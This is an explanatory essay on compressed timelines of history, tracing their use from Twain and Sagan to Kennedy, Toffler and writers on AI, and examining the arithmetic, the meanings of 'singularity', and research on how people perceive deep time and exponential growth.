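# Compressed Timelines of History and the Case for Accelerating Change

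## What a compressed timeline is

A compressed timeline maps a very long history onto a short, familiar span, such as a day, a year or a human lifetime, and keeps every interval in proportion. Science writers have long used the device to convey the age of the Earth or the universe. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which fits the history of the universe into twelve months, is probably the best-known example. Some writers on technology now use it to open an argument that change is speeding up and that artificial intelligence (AI) may soon transform the world.

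The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a short compressed timeline in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* If the Earth had formed one year ago, he said, the human species would be 10 minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. The timeline takes up about ten seconds of the sixteen-and-a-half-minute talk. Bostrom went straight from it to a graph of world economic output over the last 10,000 years, and then to machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human mind.

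### The conversion

One formula produces every figure on a compressed timeline:

length on the new scale = (years ago ÷ total span in years) × length of the new span

Bostrom's version compresses the age of the Earth, about 4.54 billion years, into one year, or roughly 31.6 million seconds, so one second stands for about 144 years. The last two seconds cover about 290 years, back to the 1720s, a few decades before the usual dates for the start of the Industrial Revolution. Ten minutes cover about 86,000 years.

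That last figure, 10 minutes, is too low for *Homo sapiens*. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a paper on how present actions might affect the distant future, puts the age of the species at about 300,000 years, or some 35 minutes. The 10 minutes probably comes from an older and more detailed Earth-year in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). There *Homo sapiens* evolved less than 12 minutes ago, agriculture began a little over a minute ago, industry less than two seconds ago, the electronic computer 0.4 seconds ago and the Internet less than 0.1 seconds ago. Just before these figures, the paper dates the species to 100,000 years ago, which converts to just under 12 minutes, but elsewhere it gives 200,000 years, or 23 minutes. Counting from *Homo habilis*, some two million years ago, would give nearly four hours.

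Whether humans appear 10 or 35 minutes before the end of the year matters little if the timeline is only meant to show how recent they are. It matters more if someone treats the intervals as data. Ten minutes is 300 times as long as the two seconds given to industry, while 35 minutes is more than 1,000 times as long, so a curve drawn through each version would bend differently. The intervals also depend on the total span chosen. If the year represented the 300,000 years of our species instead of the age of the Earth, 250 years of industry would last about seven hours.

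### Linear and logarithmic scales

The formula multiplies every date by the same constant, so a compressed timeline has a linear scale, on which equal lengths stand for equal numbers of years. Evenly spaced marks might fall at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 years ago. On a logarithmic scale, equal lengths stand for equal ratios, so evenly spaced marks might fall at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago.

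Suppose someone draws the Earth's history as a line one metre long. On a linear scale, the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* fill the last fifteenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic scale that runs from 4.54 billion years ago to one year ago, they fill 57 centimetres. The period from the first *Homo sapiens* to the first farms takes up 15 centimetres, and the period from the first farms to the first factories takes up 17, although the earlier period lasted thirty times as long. A logarithmic scale also cannot show the present, because "zero years ago" lies infinitely far along it, so whoever draws the chart has to decide where it stops.

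### Four words about growth

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. At 2 per cent growth a year this is about 35 years, and at 7 per cent about 10.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 8 after thirty. On a graph with a linear vertical scale, the curve looks flat at first and steep near the end, whatever end date is chosen, because each doubling adds as much as the total before it. On a logarithmic vertical scale, the same curve is a straight line. The quantity keeps growing but never becomes infinite, so the curve has no special date. Getting a date from it requires choosing a threshold and finding when the curve crosses it.

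Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity grows. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, quotes an example from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are AI programs of human ability running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they do their next two years of work in one year, the following two in six months, and the two after that in three months. Computer speed is 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the original after 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 years. These values lie on the curve 4 ÷ (4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years, which goes to infinity at *t* = 4, its finite-time singularity. With a constant doubling time of two years, speed at year four would be 4 times the original.

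Nothing physical can follow such a curve to the end because, as Chalmers says, the laws of physics limit both speed and intelligence, though he thinks the limits may be far above human level. He also notes that Yudkowsky had since marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

If *x* is the quantity and *k* a constant, exponential growth obeys d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. The simplest hyperbolic growth obeys d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to *x*. World population is a rough historical example of a falling doubling time. Bostrom puts it at about 5 million people 10,000 years ago, 200 million in the year 1, one billion in 1835 and 6.6 billion when he wrote. The average doubling time over those three intervals was roughly 1,500 years, then 800, then a little over 60. Either a smooth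 hyperbola or a few exponential periods, each faster than the one before, could produce such figures, and four data points are too few to show which did.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*C*), where *C* is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 and a start of 1, a logistic curve that begins by almost doubling at each step runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. An exponential curve with the same start runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128. The two are nearly the same over the first four steps, so an observer with slightly noisy measurements couldn't tell which one they were measuring.

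### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann, 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, had been friends for 25 years with von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. He recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and changing the way people live. It looked to them as if humanity was heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

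This is Ulam's summary of a conversation between friends. It does not quote von Neumann, and it describes only the appearance of approaching a singularity. That makes it weaker evidence of a prediction by von Neumann than later writers often suggest. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), for example, says that he forecast the singularity's arrival. The published wording was already in Ulam's first draft, a typescript he sent to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer at the end of December 1957 with a warning that he had written it in haste (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

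On the next printed page, Ulam writes that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history led him to think about the future by a kind of "analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War proved right, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

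"Essential singularity" is also a term from complex analysis. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, whereas a hyperbola just goes to infinity. The two mathematicians may or may not have had this meaning in mind. If they did, the term fits a loss of predictability better than it fits a hyperbola.

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity", used it to mean a limit to foresight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which "our models must be discarded". Minds greater than human would drive events beyond that point, and he thought people could no more foresee the results than animals can foresee the results of human actions. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.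 Eden traces this use of the word to black holes, where an event horizon hides whatever lies inside from anyone outside. A singularity in this sense does not require any quantity to become infinite.

A different idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. Chalmers treats this runaway self-improvement as the core meaning of "singularity". He distinguishes it from a loose sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite.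 More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip production. It describes the software loop as having the shortest time lags and as likely to be automated first.

Each of these meanings can hold without the others. A formula fitted to population figures can reach infinity in a given year without involving any machines. Self-improving machines could advance quickly until they reached a physical limit, with no infinity, and where they would stop might be fairly predictable. A large war could make the future unforeseeable without any technological progress. So a writer who finds the year in which a fitted curve becomes infinite and announces it as the arrival of superintelligence has switched from one meaning to another.

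Yudkowsky made a related complaint on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He sorted believers in a singularity into three schools, called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Their modest claims support one another: new technology speeds up the development of more technology, minds better than ours would make the future very strange, and such minds could improve themselves. The schools tend to conflict when they make bolder claims. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That assumes the future stays predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. It also assumes the old pace continues, which an intelligence explosion would prevent.

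### From the timeline to a forecast

Bostrom's argument in his TED talk is more careful than a simple extrapolation. After compressing Earth's history into a year and showing a graph of output, he calls the present an "anomaly" and asks what caused it. He says the immediate cause is technology, but the deeper cause is a set of fairly minor changes that separate human brains from those of other apes. Further changes to "the substrate of thinking" might therefore also have enormous consequences, and he thinks machine superintelligence would be such a change. It would bring about a "telescoping of the future", in which technologies that humans might have taken very long to develop arrive quickly. His only dates come from a survey that asked AI experts when there would be a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. That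 estimate doesn't draw on the timeline, which Bostrom uses to challenge the feeling that present conditions are normal.

Other versions ask the timeline to carry more of the weight. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The recent era is short. On a linear scale, industry and even agriculture occupy a tiny final part of the past.
2. Important events crowd into that short era. The community wiki of the web forum LessWrong claims, for example, that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 years before them. The conversion formula cannot establish this, because someone must first decide which events count.
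3. The crowding follows an accelerating curve. Eden reads the milestones in Sagan's calendar this way, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has drawn well-known charts to the same effect. Here the choice between an exponential, a hyperbolic and a logistic curve begins to matter.
4. The present is therefore an unusual time, unlike nearly all of the past.
5. An unusual present makes a still more unusual future likely, and soon. In most recent versions AI brings it about, and in some the curve itself gives the date.

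## Who has used compressed timelines, and to argue what

Few of the best-known compressed timelines go through all five steps. Mark Twain and Carl Sagan stopped at the first and used the shortness of human history to argue against human self-importance. John F. Kennedy and the writer Alvin Toffler listed inventions, pointed out how many came near the end, and told their audiences to expect more. The blogger Tim Urban made a similar argument about AI in 2015. These uses overlap in time, since Sagan published his calendar fifteen years after Kennedy's speech and textbooks still use it as he did.

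### Against human self-importance

Twain wrote *Was The World Made For Man?* (Twain, 1962) around April 1903 and never published it. It satirizes the evolutionary theorist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had revived the idea that the Earth lies at the centre of the stellar universe and is the only habitable globe. Twain pretends to agree. He says the Earth is 100 million years old and humans have been on it for 32,000 years, so it took 99,968,000 years to prepare it for them. The oyster took the first 19 million years to produce, and Twain thinks it "reasonably certain" that the oyster believed those years were a preparation for itself. Fish and coal took another 20 million years, and reptiles 30 million. Birds, mammals and finally the monkey took nearly all the rest.

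Mark Twain wrote that if the Eiffel Tower's height stood for the age of the world, the skin of paint on the knob at the top would stand for man's share. He joked that anybody could see the tower was built for the paint. He was mocking the mistake of treating the world's long history before humans as evidence that it was made for them.

The attribution to Twain is secure because the manuscript survives. The Mark Twain Project's scholarly edition, *Was the World made for Man?*, traces his figures to a book on human evolution that he had recently acquired. It also notes that Twain credited the 32,000 years to the wrong Spencer, naming the philosopher Herbert Spencer instead of the geologist Joseph Spencer. The paint is an exaggeration, because Time magazine gives the tower's height as 984 feet, which makes the human share nearly four inches thick on Twain's own figures. With modern dates for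 the Earth and *Homo sapiens*, it would be about three-quarters of an inch. The essay first appeared in print in 1962, so earlier writers can't have taken the idea from it unless they saw the manuscript.

In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one year. He took the universe to be 15 billion years old, so each second stands for about 475 years. The Milky Way forms on 1 May, the Earth on 14 September and life on 25 September. Dinosaurs appear on Christmas Eve, and "men and women" at 10:30 p.m. on New Year's Eve. That is about 2.6 million years ago, so Sagan was counting from early members of the genus *Homo*. Our species would appear about ten minutes before midnight. All of recorded history takes up the last ten seconds.

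Astronomers have since revised the age of the universe to 13.8 billion years. In an updated version, Globaia's *The Cosmic Year*, each second therefore represents 438 years, and recorded history takes up about 11 seconds. The revision doesn't affect Sagan's point.

He called making such calendars "inevitably humbling", but added that what happens on Earth at the start of the next cosmic year will depend very much on human wisdom and sensitivity.

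Sagan didn't claim that the calendar shows change speeding up. He cautioned that we have "detailed records only for the very end of the cosmic year" and that other minutes in the history of life must have been just as rich. (Oddly, one of his examples is a minute on the morning of 6 April, before the Milky Way existed on his own calendar.) He also apologized for leaving art, music, literature and four political revolutions out of the last ten seconds. Reading the calendar as a record of acceleration, as Eden does, means setting these warnings aside.

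Sagan's television series *Cosmos* (1980) brought the calendar to a much larger audience. Teachers have mostly used it to make the same point he did. A Macmillan world history textbook, for instance, uses it to tease "egocentric creatures" who devote nearly all their history books to one species, an "upstart primate" that arrived in the last few minutes of December.

### The crowding of inventions

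The historian James Harvey Robinson drew a different lesson from a timeline that consists mostly of inventions. In *The Mind in the Making* (1921), he compressed 500,000 years of human existence into fifty, so that one year stands for 10,000. He imagines a single generation that has to work out all of civilization for itself. It wanders and hunts for 49 years. At the start of the fiftieth year some members begin to farm, and six months later a few invent writing. By the end of that year their printing press is a fortnight old and their steam engine not quite a week old. They discovered the possibilities of electricity "only yesterday". In the last few hours they have learned to fly and to travel under water, and have used both skills to fight the First World War.

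Robinson acknowledged that the total span was a guess. Elsewhere in the book he says humans may have existed for a million years, which would halve every interval on his timeline and put the first farms six months before the end.

He was writing about inherited belief and made no forecast from this. He argued that modern knowledge was "altogether too recent to have gone very deep", so people still held ideas about religion, morals and society that began as the mistakes of much more ignorant ancestors. He wanted readers to re-examine those ideas. He also thought human beings were naturally lethargic and suspicious of innovation, so he is an unlikely source for the view that progress can't be stopped.

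Kennedy did take that view. He gave his *Address at Rice University on the Nation's Space Effort* (Kennedy, 1962) in Houston on 12 September, to about 40,000 people, to build support for the American space programme. Like Robinson, he used a fifty-year scale, but his covered only 50,000 years, so each year stands for 1,000. The resemblance may be a coincidence. Kennedy's adviser Ted Sorensen wrote the early drafts, so the timeline may not have been Kennedy's idea.

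In the transcript published as *The Space Challenge* (Kennedy, 1962), Kennedy calls the 50,000 years "man's recorded history". That can't be right, because people learn to write only five years before the end of his own timeline. The table compares his other figures with the usual dates for the earliest evidence, the discovery or the first working example. On his scale, a month stands for about 83 years, a week for about 19 and a day for just under three.

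| Event | Kennedy's figure | Usual date | Usual date on his scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes made of skins | About 10 years ago | Sewing needles some 40,000 years old | 40 years ago |
| Shelters other than caves | About 10 years ago | Huts some 23,000 years old | 23 years ago |
| Writing and wheeled carts | 5 years ago | 3500–3200 BC | 5.2–5.5 years ago |
| Christianity | Less than 2 years ago | About AD 30 | 1.9 years ago |
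| Printing press | This year | About 1450 | 6 months ago |
| Steam engine | Less than 2 months ago | 1712 (Newcomen); 1769 (Watt's patent) | 3 months ago; 2.3 months ago |
| Telephone, electric light, car, aeroplane | Last month | 1876, 1879, 1886, 1903 | 31, 30, 28 and 22 days ago |
| Penicillin, television, nuclear reactor | Last week | 1928, 1926, 1942 | 12, 13 and 7 days ago |

Kennedy's timeline is fairly good for a political speech. His figures for writing, Christianity and the inventions of the late nineteenth century are about right, but wherever he is clearly wrong, he puts the event too close to the present. He is also inconsistent, because he dates the telephone and the car from their invention, while penicillin and television belong in the last week only if he counts from the 1940s, when they came into wide use. And he mentions Newton's work on gravity straight after the steam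 engine, although Newton published it 25 years before Newcomen built his engine.

Correcting the dates would spread the inventions out a little, but most of them would still fall within the last few weeks. Kennedy's argument from the timeline is weaker than the timeline itself. He called the pace "breathtaking" and took this "capsule history" to show that man in his quest for progress "cannot be deterred". He concluded that space exploration would go ahead whether or not the United States joined in, and that a country that wanted to lead other nations had better lead in space. He then defended a space budget of 5.4 billion dollars a year. But a list of things that people did invent can't show that nothing could have stopped them, let alone that a particular project will go ahead.

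Later events in space partly supported and partly undercut Kennedy's picture of accelerating progress. He said that if the spacecraft then on its way to Venus succeeded, "we will have literally reached the stars before midnight tonight". It flew past the planet that December, about two hours after the speech on his scale. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, two and a half days after the speech. The last Apollo landing came some thirty hours later, in December 1972. Nobody landed there again for the next fifty years, or more than two weeks on his scale.

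Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) also starts 50,000 years ago, but divides the time into roughly 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. He says people spent 650 of these in caves. Only in the last 70 could one generation leave writing for the next, and only in the last six did masses of people see a printed word. Electric motors have been used only in the last two lifetimes, and most of the goods in daily use were developed in the 800th.

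Toffler introduces these figures with the words "It has been observed" and cites no source for them, though he does for many of the quotations around them. He therefore probably took the 800 lifetimes from someone else, but it is unclear who first worked them out. The 650 cave lifetimes end about 9,300 years before he wrote, close to Kennedy's date for leaving the cave, which suggests a common source but doesn't prove one. Like Kennedy, Toffler tends to date things late. He dates writing to seventy lifetimes ago, or about 4,300 years, but the earliest writing is some 5,200 years old, or 84 lifetimes.

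Toffler supplemented the timeline with employment figures to argue that the 800th lifetime was "a sharp break with all past human experience". By the time he wrote, agriculture employed less than 15 per cent of workers in a dozen major countries, and in the United States white-collar workers had outnumbered blue-collar ones outside farming since about 1956. In his account, farming had lasted ten thousand years, but industry had lasted only a century or two before a "super-industrial" society began to replace it.

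Toffler expected change to keep accelerating, and this alarmed him. He predicted that millions of people would suffer from "future shock", his name for the disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time, and argued that society needed to "halt the runaway acceleration". Kennedy had used much the same 50,000 years to urge Americans to move faster, so the timeline alone doesn't show whether rapid change is good or bad.

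### Always in the middle of history

Toffler supports his timeline with a remark by the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said he was born roughly "in the middle of human history", because almost as much had happened after his birth as before it. Boulding meant that for many statistical series, the date that splits the total in half was within living memory. Kennedy similarly said in his speech that most of the scientists who had ever lived were alive and working, and that the number in the United States was doubling every 12 years.

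Both statements would be true at any time under steady exponential growth, although they seem to describe a special moment. If annual output doubles every 50 years, half of everything ever produced dates from the last 50 years, and this would have been just as true two centuries earlier. Likewise, if the number of people becoming scientists doubles every 12 years and each works for 40 years, about 90 per cent of all the scientists there have ever been are now at work, and that share stays the same as long as the doubling continues.

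So Boulding's and Kennedy's facts are good evidence of growth but poor evidence that the percentage growth rate was rising. They also don't show that growth would continue, because a logistic curve produces the same figures in its early stages.

### The span suits the conclusion

The writers who wanted to humble their readers chose very long spans of history, while those who wanted to discuss inventions mostly chose short ones. The table shows how much of each compressed timeline covers the last 250 years, roughly the age of industry.

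| Version | History covered | Compressed into | Room for 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twain | 100 million years | The Eiffel Tower | 0.75 millimetres |
| Sagan | 15 billion years | One year | Half a second |
| Robinson | 500,000 years | 50 years | 9 days |
| Kennedy | 50,000 years | 50 years | 3 months |
| Toffler | 50,000 years | 800 lifetimes | 4 lifetimes |

On Sagan's calendar the printing press, the steam engine and the computer all fall within about the last second, too close together to show a change of pace. Kennedy needed a span short enough to put them weeks or months apart. He chose 50,000 years, though nothing about the human past made that the natural place to start. If he had used Robinson's 500,000, his electric lights and aeroplanes would have fallen within the last three days, along with penicillin and nuclear power, and he would have had much less to say about each new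 week.

Bostrom's timeline, which compresses Earth's history into one year, is an exception because he used it to open an argument about technology. He showed the finer detail in his graph of economic output.

### From inventions to AI

In *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay on his blog Wait But Why, Urban (2015) uses a thought experiment instead of a calendar. He asks readers to imagine bringing a man from 1750 to 2015 and showing him around. The visitor would see cars on a motorway, hear a concert from fifty years earlier and talk to people who had been across the ocean that same day. In a talk covered by Knowledge at Wharton, Urban made George Washington the visitor and said that he would die, not just be shocked. Urban half-jokingly calls the amount of progress needed to kill someone in this way a "Die Progress Unit".

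Urban then gives Washington the time machine. He doubts that Leonardo da Vinci would die if Washington brought him from about 1500 to 1750. For the visitor to die, Washington would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from before the start of farming, who had never seen a large crowd or a city. So the unit of progress that ended in 1750 took more than ten thousand years, and the next took about 265.

Urban fixes the amount of change and counts the years, whereas Kennedy fixed the number of years in each unit and looked at how many inventions fell into it. Urban's version isn't strictly a compressed timeline, because it doesn't map one span of time onto another. Its advantage is that it directly addresses what matters, how different the world became, but its only measure of this is his guess about how a stranger would react. Someone who thinks that da Vinci would have died too, or that Washington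 would have got used to cars within a week, gets different numbers.

If Urban's guesses are right, much more changed between 1750 and 2015 than between 1500 and 1750, a period of similar length. Few would dispute that, since the later period includes all of industrialization. But Urban says that progress has gone from linear to exponential, and to show that he would also need to compare earlier and later parts of the 1750–2015 period. If a man from 1880 would find 2015 no more shocking than a man from 1750 would have found 1880, the pace of change rose once, with industrialization, and has been roughly steady since. The time machine story is as consistent with that history as it is with continuing acceleration.

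The essay, which also circulates as *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), uses the story to prepare readers for a claim about AI. It opens with Vinge's view that we are close to a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Urban suggests that readers can't rely on their own sense that things are normal, because someone standing on a graph of progress can't see what lies to the right. The time machine story follows under the heading "The Far Future—Coming Soon", and the essay then turns to machines that might improve themselves until they far surpass humans. The argument about AI depends on those later parts. The story of the man from 1750 can make a huge change seem less absurd, but it doesn't help readers judge whether self-improving machines are possible or when they might arrive.

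People introducing newcomers to AI risk quickly began using the essay. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI, recommended it within five months of its publication, when Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called it "a perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, now includes a recording of Urban's essay in its audio series of course readings. BlueDot summarizes the essay as using historical analogies to show why AI progress might accelerate much faster than people expect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has applied the idea of compression to the future, forecasting a "compressed 21st century" in which AI brings about many decades of progress in a few years.

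## What shrinking the scale shows, and what readers take from it

A compressed timeline multiplies every length of time by the same number, so the ratio between any two stays the same. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago, a ratio of 48 to 1. On Bostrom's Earth-year, farming began 83 seconds ago and industry 1.7 seconds ago, which is still a ratio of 48 to 1.

Growth looks far more dramatic after the conversion only because the unit of time is different. Each second of the Earth-year stands for 144 years, so an economy that grows at 2 per cent a year grows about seventeenfold every second. A growth rate that was constant before the conversion stays constant, and one that was rising still rises in the same proportion.

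A compressed timeline shows that an era is short relative to the chosen span, but not how fast things changed within that era. Suppose ten equally important inventions appeared during the 250 years of industry. They might have come every 25 years, mostly before 1850, or mostly since 1950. Industry fills the last 1.7 seconds of the Earth-year in all three cases.

There is also nothing special about a major development being only seconds old. In 3000 BC, writing had existed for about 300 years, so a Sumerian scribe who knew the age of the Earth could have correctly said that writing appeared two seconds ago on this scale.

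### The choice of denominator

The table keeps the industrial era at 250 years and changes only the history around it.

| History covered | Compressed into | Room for 250 years of industry | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe, 13.8 billion years | One year | 0.6 seconds | 1 part in 55 million |
| The Earth, 4.54 billion years | One year | 1.7 seconds | 1 part in 18 million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 300,000 years | One day | 72 seconds | 1 part in 1,200 |
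| Farming, 12,000 years | One day | 30 minutes | 1 part in 48 |

Industry's share of the farming timeline is over a million times larger than its share of the universe timeline. When the farming timeline is scaled to a day, industry takes up half an hour, which is fairly short but wouldn't shock an audience. Most of the shock in the well-known versions therefore comes from the length of the total span.

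The appropriate denominator depends on the question. The billions of years before toolmakers existed seem irrelevant to the history of technology. A writer arguing that intelligence can transform a planet has a better reason to start with the Earth's formation, because the comparison then includes the long period without intelligence. But comparing a planet with and without intelligent life doesn't show whether the effects of intelligence are growing faster now than they were a century ago.

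### What it takes to get to acceleration

To conclude from a timeline that change is speeding up, a reader needs three further premises.

Anyone who says that change sped up has to say how they measured it. They could use population, output per person, life expectancy or the number of new inventions, or some combination of these. These measures can disagree. A farming society might double its population over several centuries while the average person gets no richer.

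The events on the timeline also have to be of comparable size. Kennedy placed the telephone, electric light, the car and the aeroplane in the same month and counted them as four inventions, but he could have counted them as one wave of industrialization. He could also have split the start of farming into the domestication of wheat, rice, maize, sheep and cattle, which happened in different places over thousands of years. Splitting recent events and grouping old ones makes the timeline more crowded near the present even if the pace of change was constant.

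Finally, the list has to cover the past evenly. *Cosmic Calendar*, a poster by Druyan and Soter based on Sagan's calendar, has 47 dated lines for the whole history of the universe. Twenty-two fall on 31 December, including eleven in the last 23 seconds. Seven whole months, or about eight billion years, have no entries. A great many stars were born and died in those months, but the poster records what interests human readers. It also leaves out the Industrial Revolution, and its last line, one second before midnight, covers Copernicus, the voyages of discovery and the beginnings of experimental science. Druyan and Soter say that most of the dates are imprecise estimates. This is fine for a poster meant to give "a sense of the grand story", but counting its lines per second would mostly measure what its makers chose to include. How people choose and remember milestones may also tilt lists towards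 the present.

Given all three premises, a reader could compare the amount of change per century in successive periods. An ordinary chart of the chosen measure would show that comparison better than a compressed timeline.

### What a logarithmic scale shows and hides

A logarithmic scale of years before the present separates events that merge into a single instant on Sagan's calendar, and it also keeps events billions of years old easy to tell apart. However, equal lengths on the chart no longer represent equal durations, so nine years can take up as much room as nine billion.

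The chart also depends on when someone draws it. On a chart drawn in 1930, the years 1900 to 1920 run from 30 to 10 years ago and fill nearly half of the space given to a factor of ten. On one drawn in 2026, they run from 126 to 106 years ago and fill less than a thirteenth of that space. The same two decades have shrunk more than sixfold because time has passed. On a linear scale, they would still be twice as long as any single decade.

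A better chart for detecting acceleration has ordinary years along the bottom and a logarithmic scale for the measured quantity up the side. Exponential growth follows a straight line on this chart, while hyperbolic growth bends upwards, so a reader can see whether the percentage growth rate is rising.

### How people picture deep time

Geology teachers often use compressed timelines. According to *Analogical Thinking in Geoscience Education*, students new to geological time are often asked to compare it with a 24-hour day, a calendar year, a tall building or a human arm. They need such help because they misjudge how much time passed between the main events of the Earth's history, though they can usually put those events in the right order.

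Parker (2011) explains that students tend to lump very large things together and very small things together, and lose the differences within each group. He concludes that at least half of teachers and students can easily grasp distances from just under a millimetre to hundreds of kilometres, but no wider range. A timeline of the Earth's history could just fit into that range. If a decade were one millimetre long, the industrial era would measure 2.5 centimetres and the whole timeline 454 kilometres.

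*Stop the clocks and the other geologic timescale metaphors too* (2017), a blog post, attributes some mistakes about scale less to perception than to not knowing the quantities involved. Its example is the idea that a base on the Moon would make it easier to reach Mars, which it compares to stopping at a friend's house down the block on a drive from New York to Los Angeles. A compressed timeline can correct this kind of error if readers know the familiar span it uses, but Twain's Eiffel Tower is less useful to someone who doesn't know how tall it is.

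In *Dealing with Big Numbers*, Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016) tested a method that builds up to long spans in stages. Learners mark a short, familiar period on a line, then a longer one on another line of the same length, and so on. On each new line, they work out how much space the earlier periods would fill. The exercise made their estimates of times and distances more accurate.

Students in an introductory geoscience course at a large American university later tried the method in class. Forty-nine of them spent an hour and a half drawing ten timelines on a one-metre line, starting with their own lives, then a human lifespan, 520 years of American history, recorded history and eventually the Earth's 4.6 billion years. Another 58, assigned at random, spent the same time on an ordinary laboratory exercise about layers of rock. All of them took a test a month later.

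One question used the standard textbook diagram of geological time, which gives most of its space to the last 542 million years, and asked students which of two eons lasted longer. Of those who had done the ordinary exercise, 69 per cent chose the eon that looks longer on the page but was much shorter, compared with 48 per cent of those who had drawn the timelines. The share who answered correctly differed less, at 30 per cent for the ordinary exercise and 37 per cent for the timelines, a small gap for groups of this size. On another question, which asked students to pick the correct timeline out of five, the two groups found the right one equally often, but those who had drawn timelines made fewer very large errors. A guest lecturer taught the new exercise, so novelty may also have helped.

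The answers to the first of those questions also show that uneven scales can mislead. Most of the students relied on the lengths in the diagram even though the relevant dates were printed on it. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a logarithmic timeline.

A later comparison covered 427 students in two classes of the same course over three semesters. At the start of each of ten lectures, one class guessed where a geological period would fall on a linear timeline, voted with clickers and then saw the answer. The other class only saw the answer, for about ten seconds. Students who guessed did better in the final exam than students in an earlier semester who were taught normally. On the question with five timelines, 76 and 73 per cent of those who guessed chose correctly in two successive semesters, compared with 62 per cent in the earlier semester.

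Students who only looked at the timeline did worse in the examination than their predecessors, and no better on the question with five timelines. The differences between semesters may have other causes, since students weren't randomly assigned to them. Seeing a linear timeline next to an unequal one may also have confused the students. But audiences for a compressed timeline usually only look at it, as this class did. Bostrom's takes about ten seconds, and the audience doesn't have to guess anything. The experiments give little reason to think that this is enough to teach people the proportions, even if they remember being surprised.

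### Millions, billions and seconds

The original numbers are hard to grasp too. *Estimating Large Numbers* describes an experiment in which people placed numbers on a line from one thousand to one billion. About half placed them in proportion to their size. Nearly all the others put one million about halfway along, as if thousand, million and billion were evenly spaced. On a line one metre long, one million belongs one millimetre from the left-hand end.

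The psychologist David Landy has found that people compare large numbers fairly well when both have the same label, such as "million". Nautilus reports that many people struggle when one number is in millions and the other in billions, and that writing out the zeros doesn't help. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) found in four studies, published as *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, that this difficulty hampers the public's understanding of government spending.

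Someone who pictures a million as half of a billion will greatly overestimate how much of the Earth's history humans have been around for. "35 minutes out of a year" should help such a person more than "300,000 years out of 4.5 billion". But seconds, minutes, days and years are also labels, and people might space them too evenly as well. The experiments on millions and billions don't settle whether they do.

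### Guessing where growth will lead

Many writers on AI also say that people can't intuitively grasp exponential growth. The standard evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. They gave people the first few values of an exponential series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Ninety per cent gave an answer less than half the correct value.

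*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives an example of such a series. An index stands at 3 in 1971, then 7, 20, 55 and 148 in 1975. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it should reach 22,026 in 1980. The paper also restates the formula that described the earlier results, in which people behave as if a true yearly multiplier of e*ᵇ* were *α*e*ᵝᵇ*. For most people *β* was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, so they took account of only a fifth or a twenty-fifth of the exponent. The factor *α* differs from person to person but is usually 1 or slightly more. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, a person would expect the index to stand at about 400 in 1980, which is less than the 613 they would get by adding the last yearly increase five more times.

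Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that more data doesn't solve the problem. People do better when the series falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Those who predicted the value for 1980 took account of more than half of the exponent on average, and the best quarter gave roughly correct answers. In a second experiment, 27 students looked at graphs with a rising and a falling curve and judged which would reach the edge first. Both curves would have reached it at the same time, but the students chose the falling one 67 per cent of the time.

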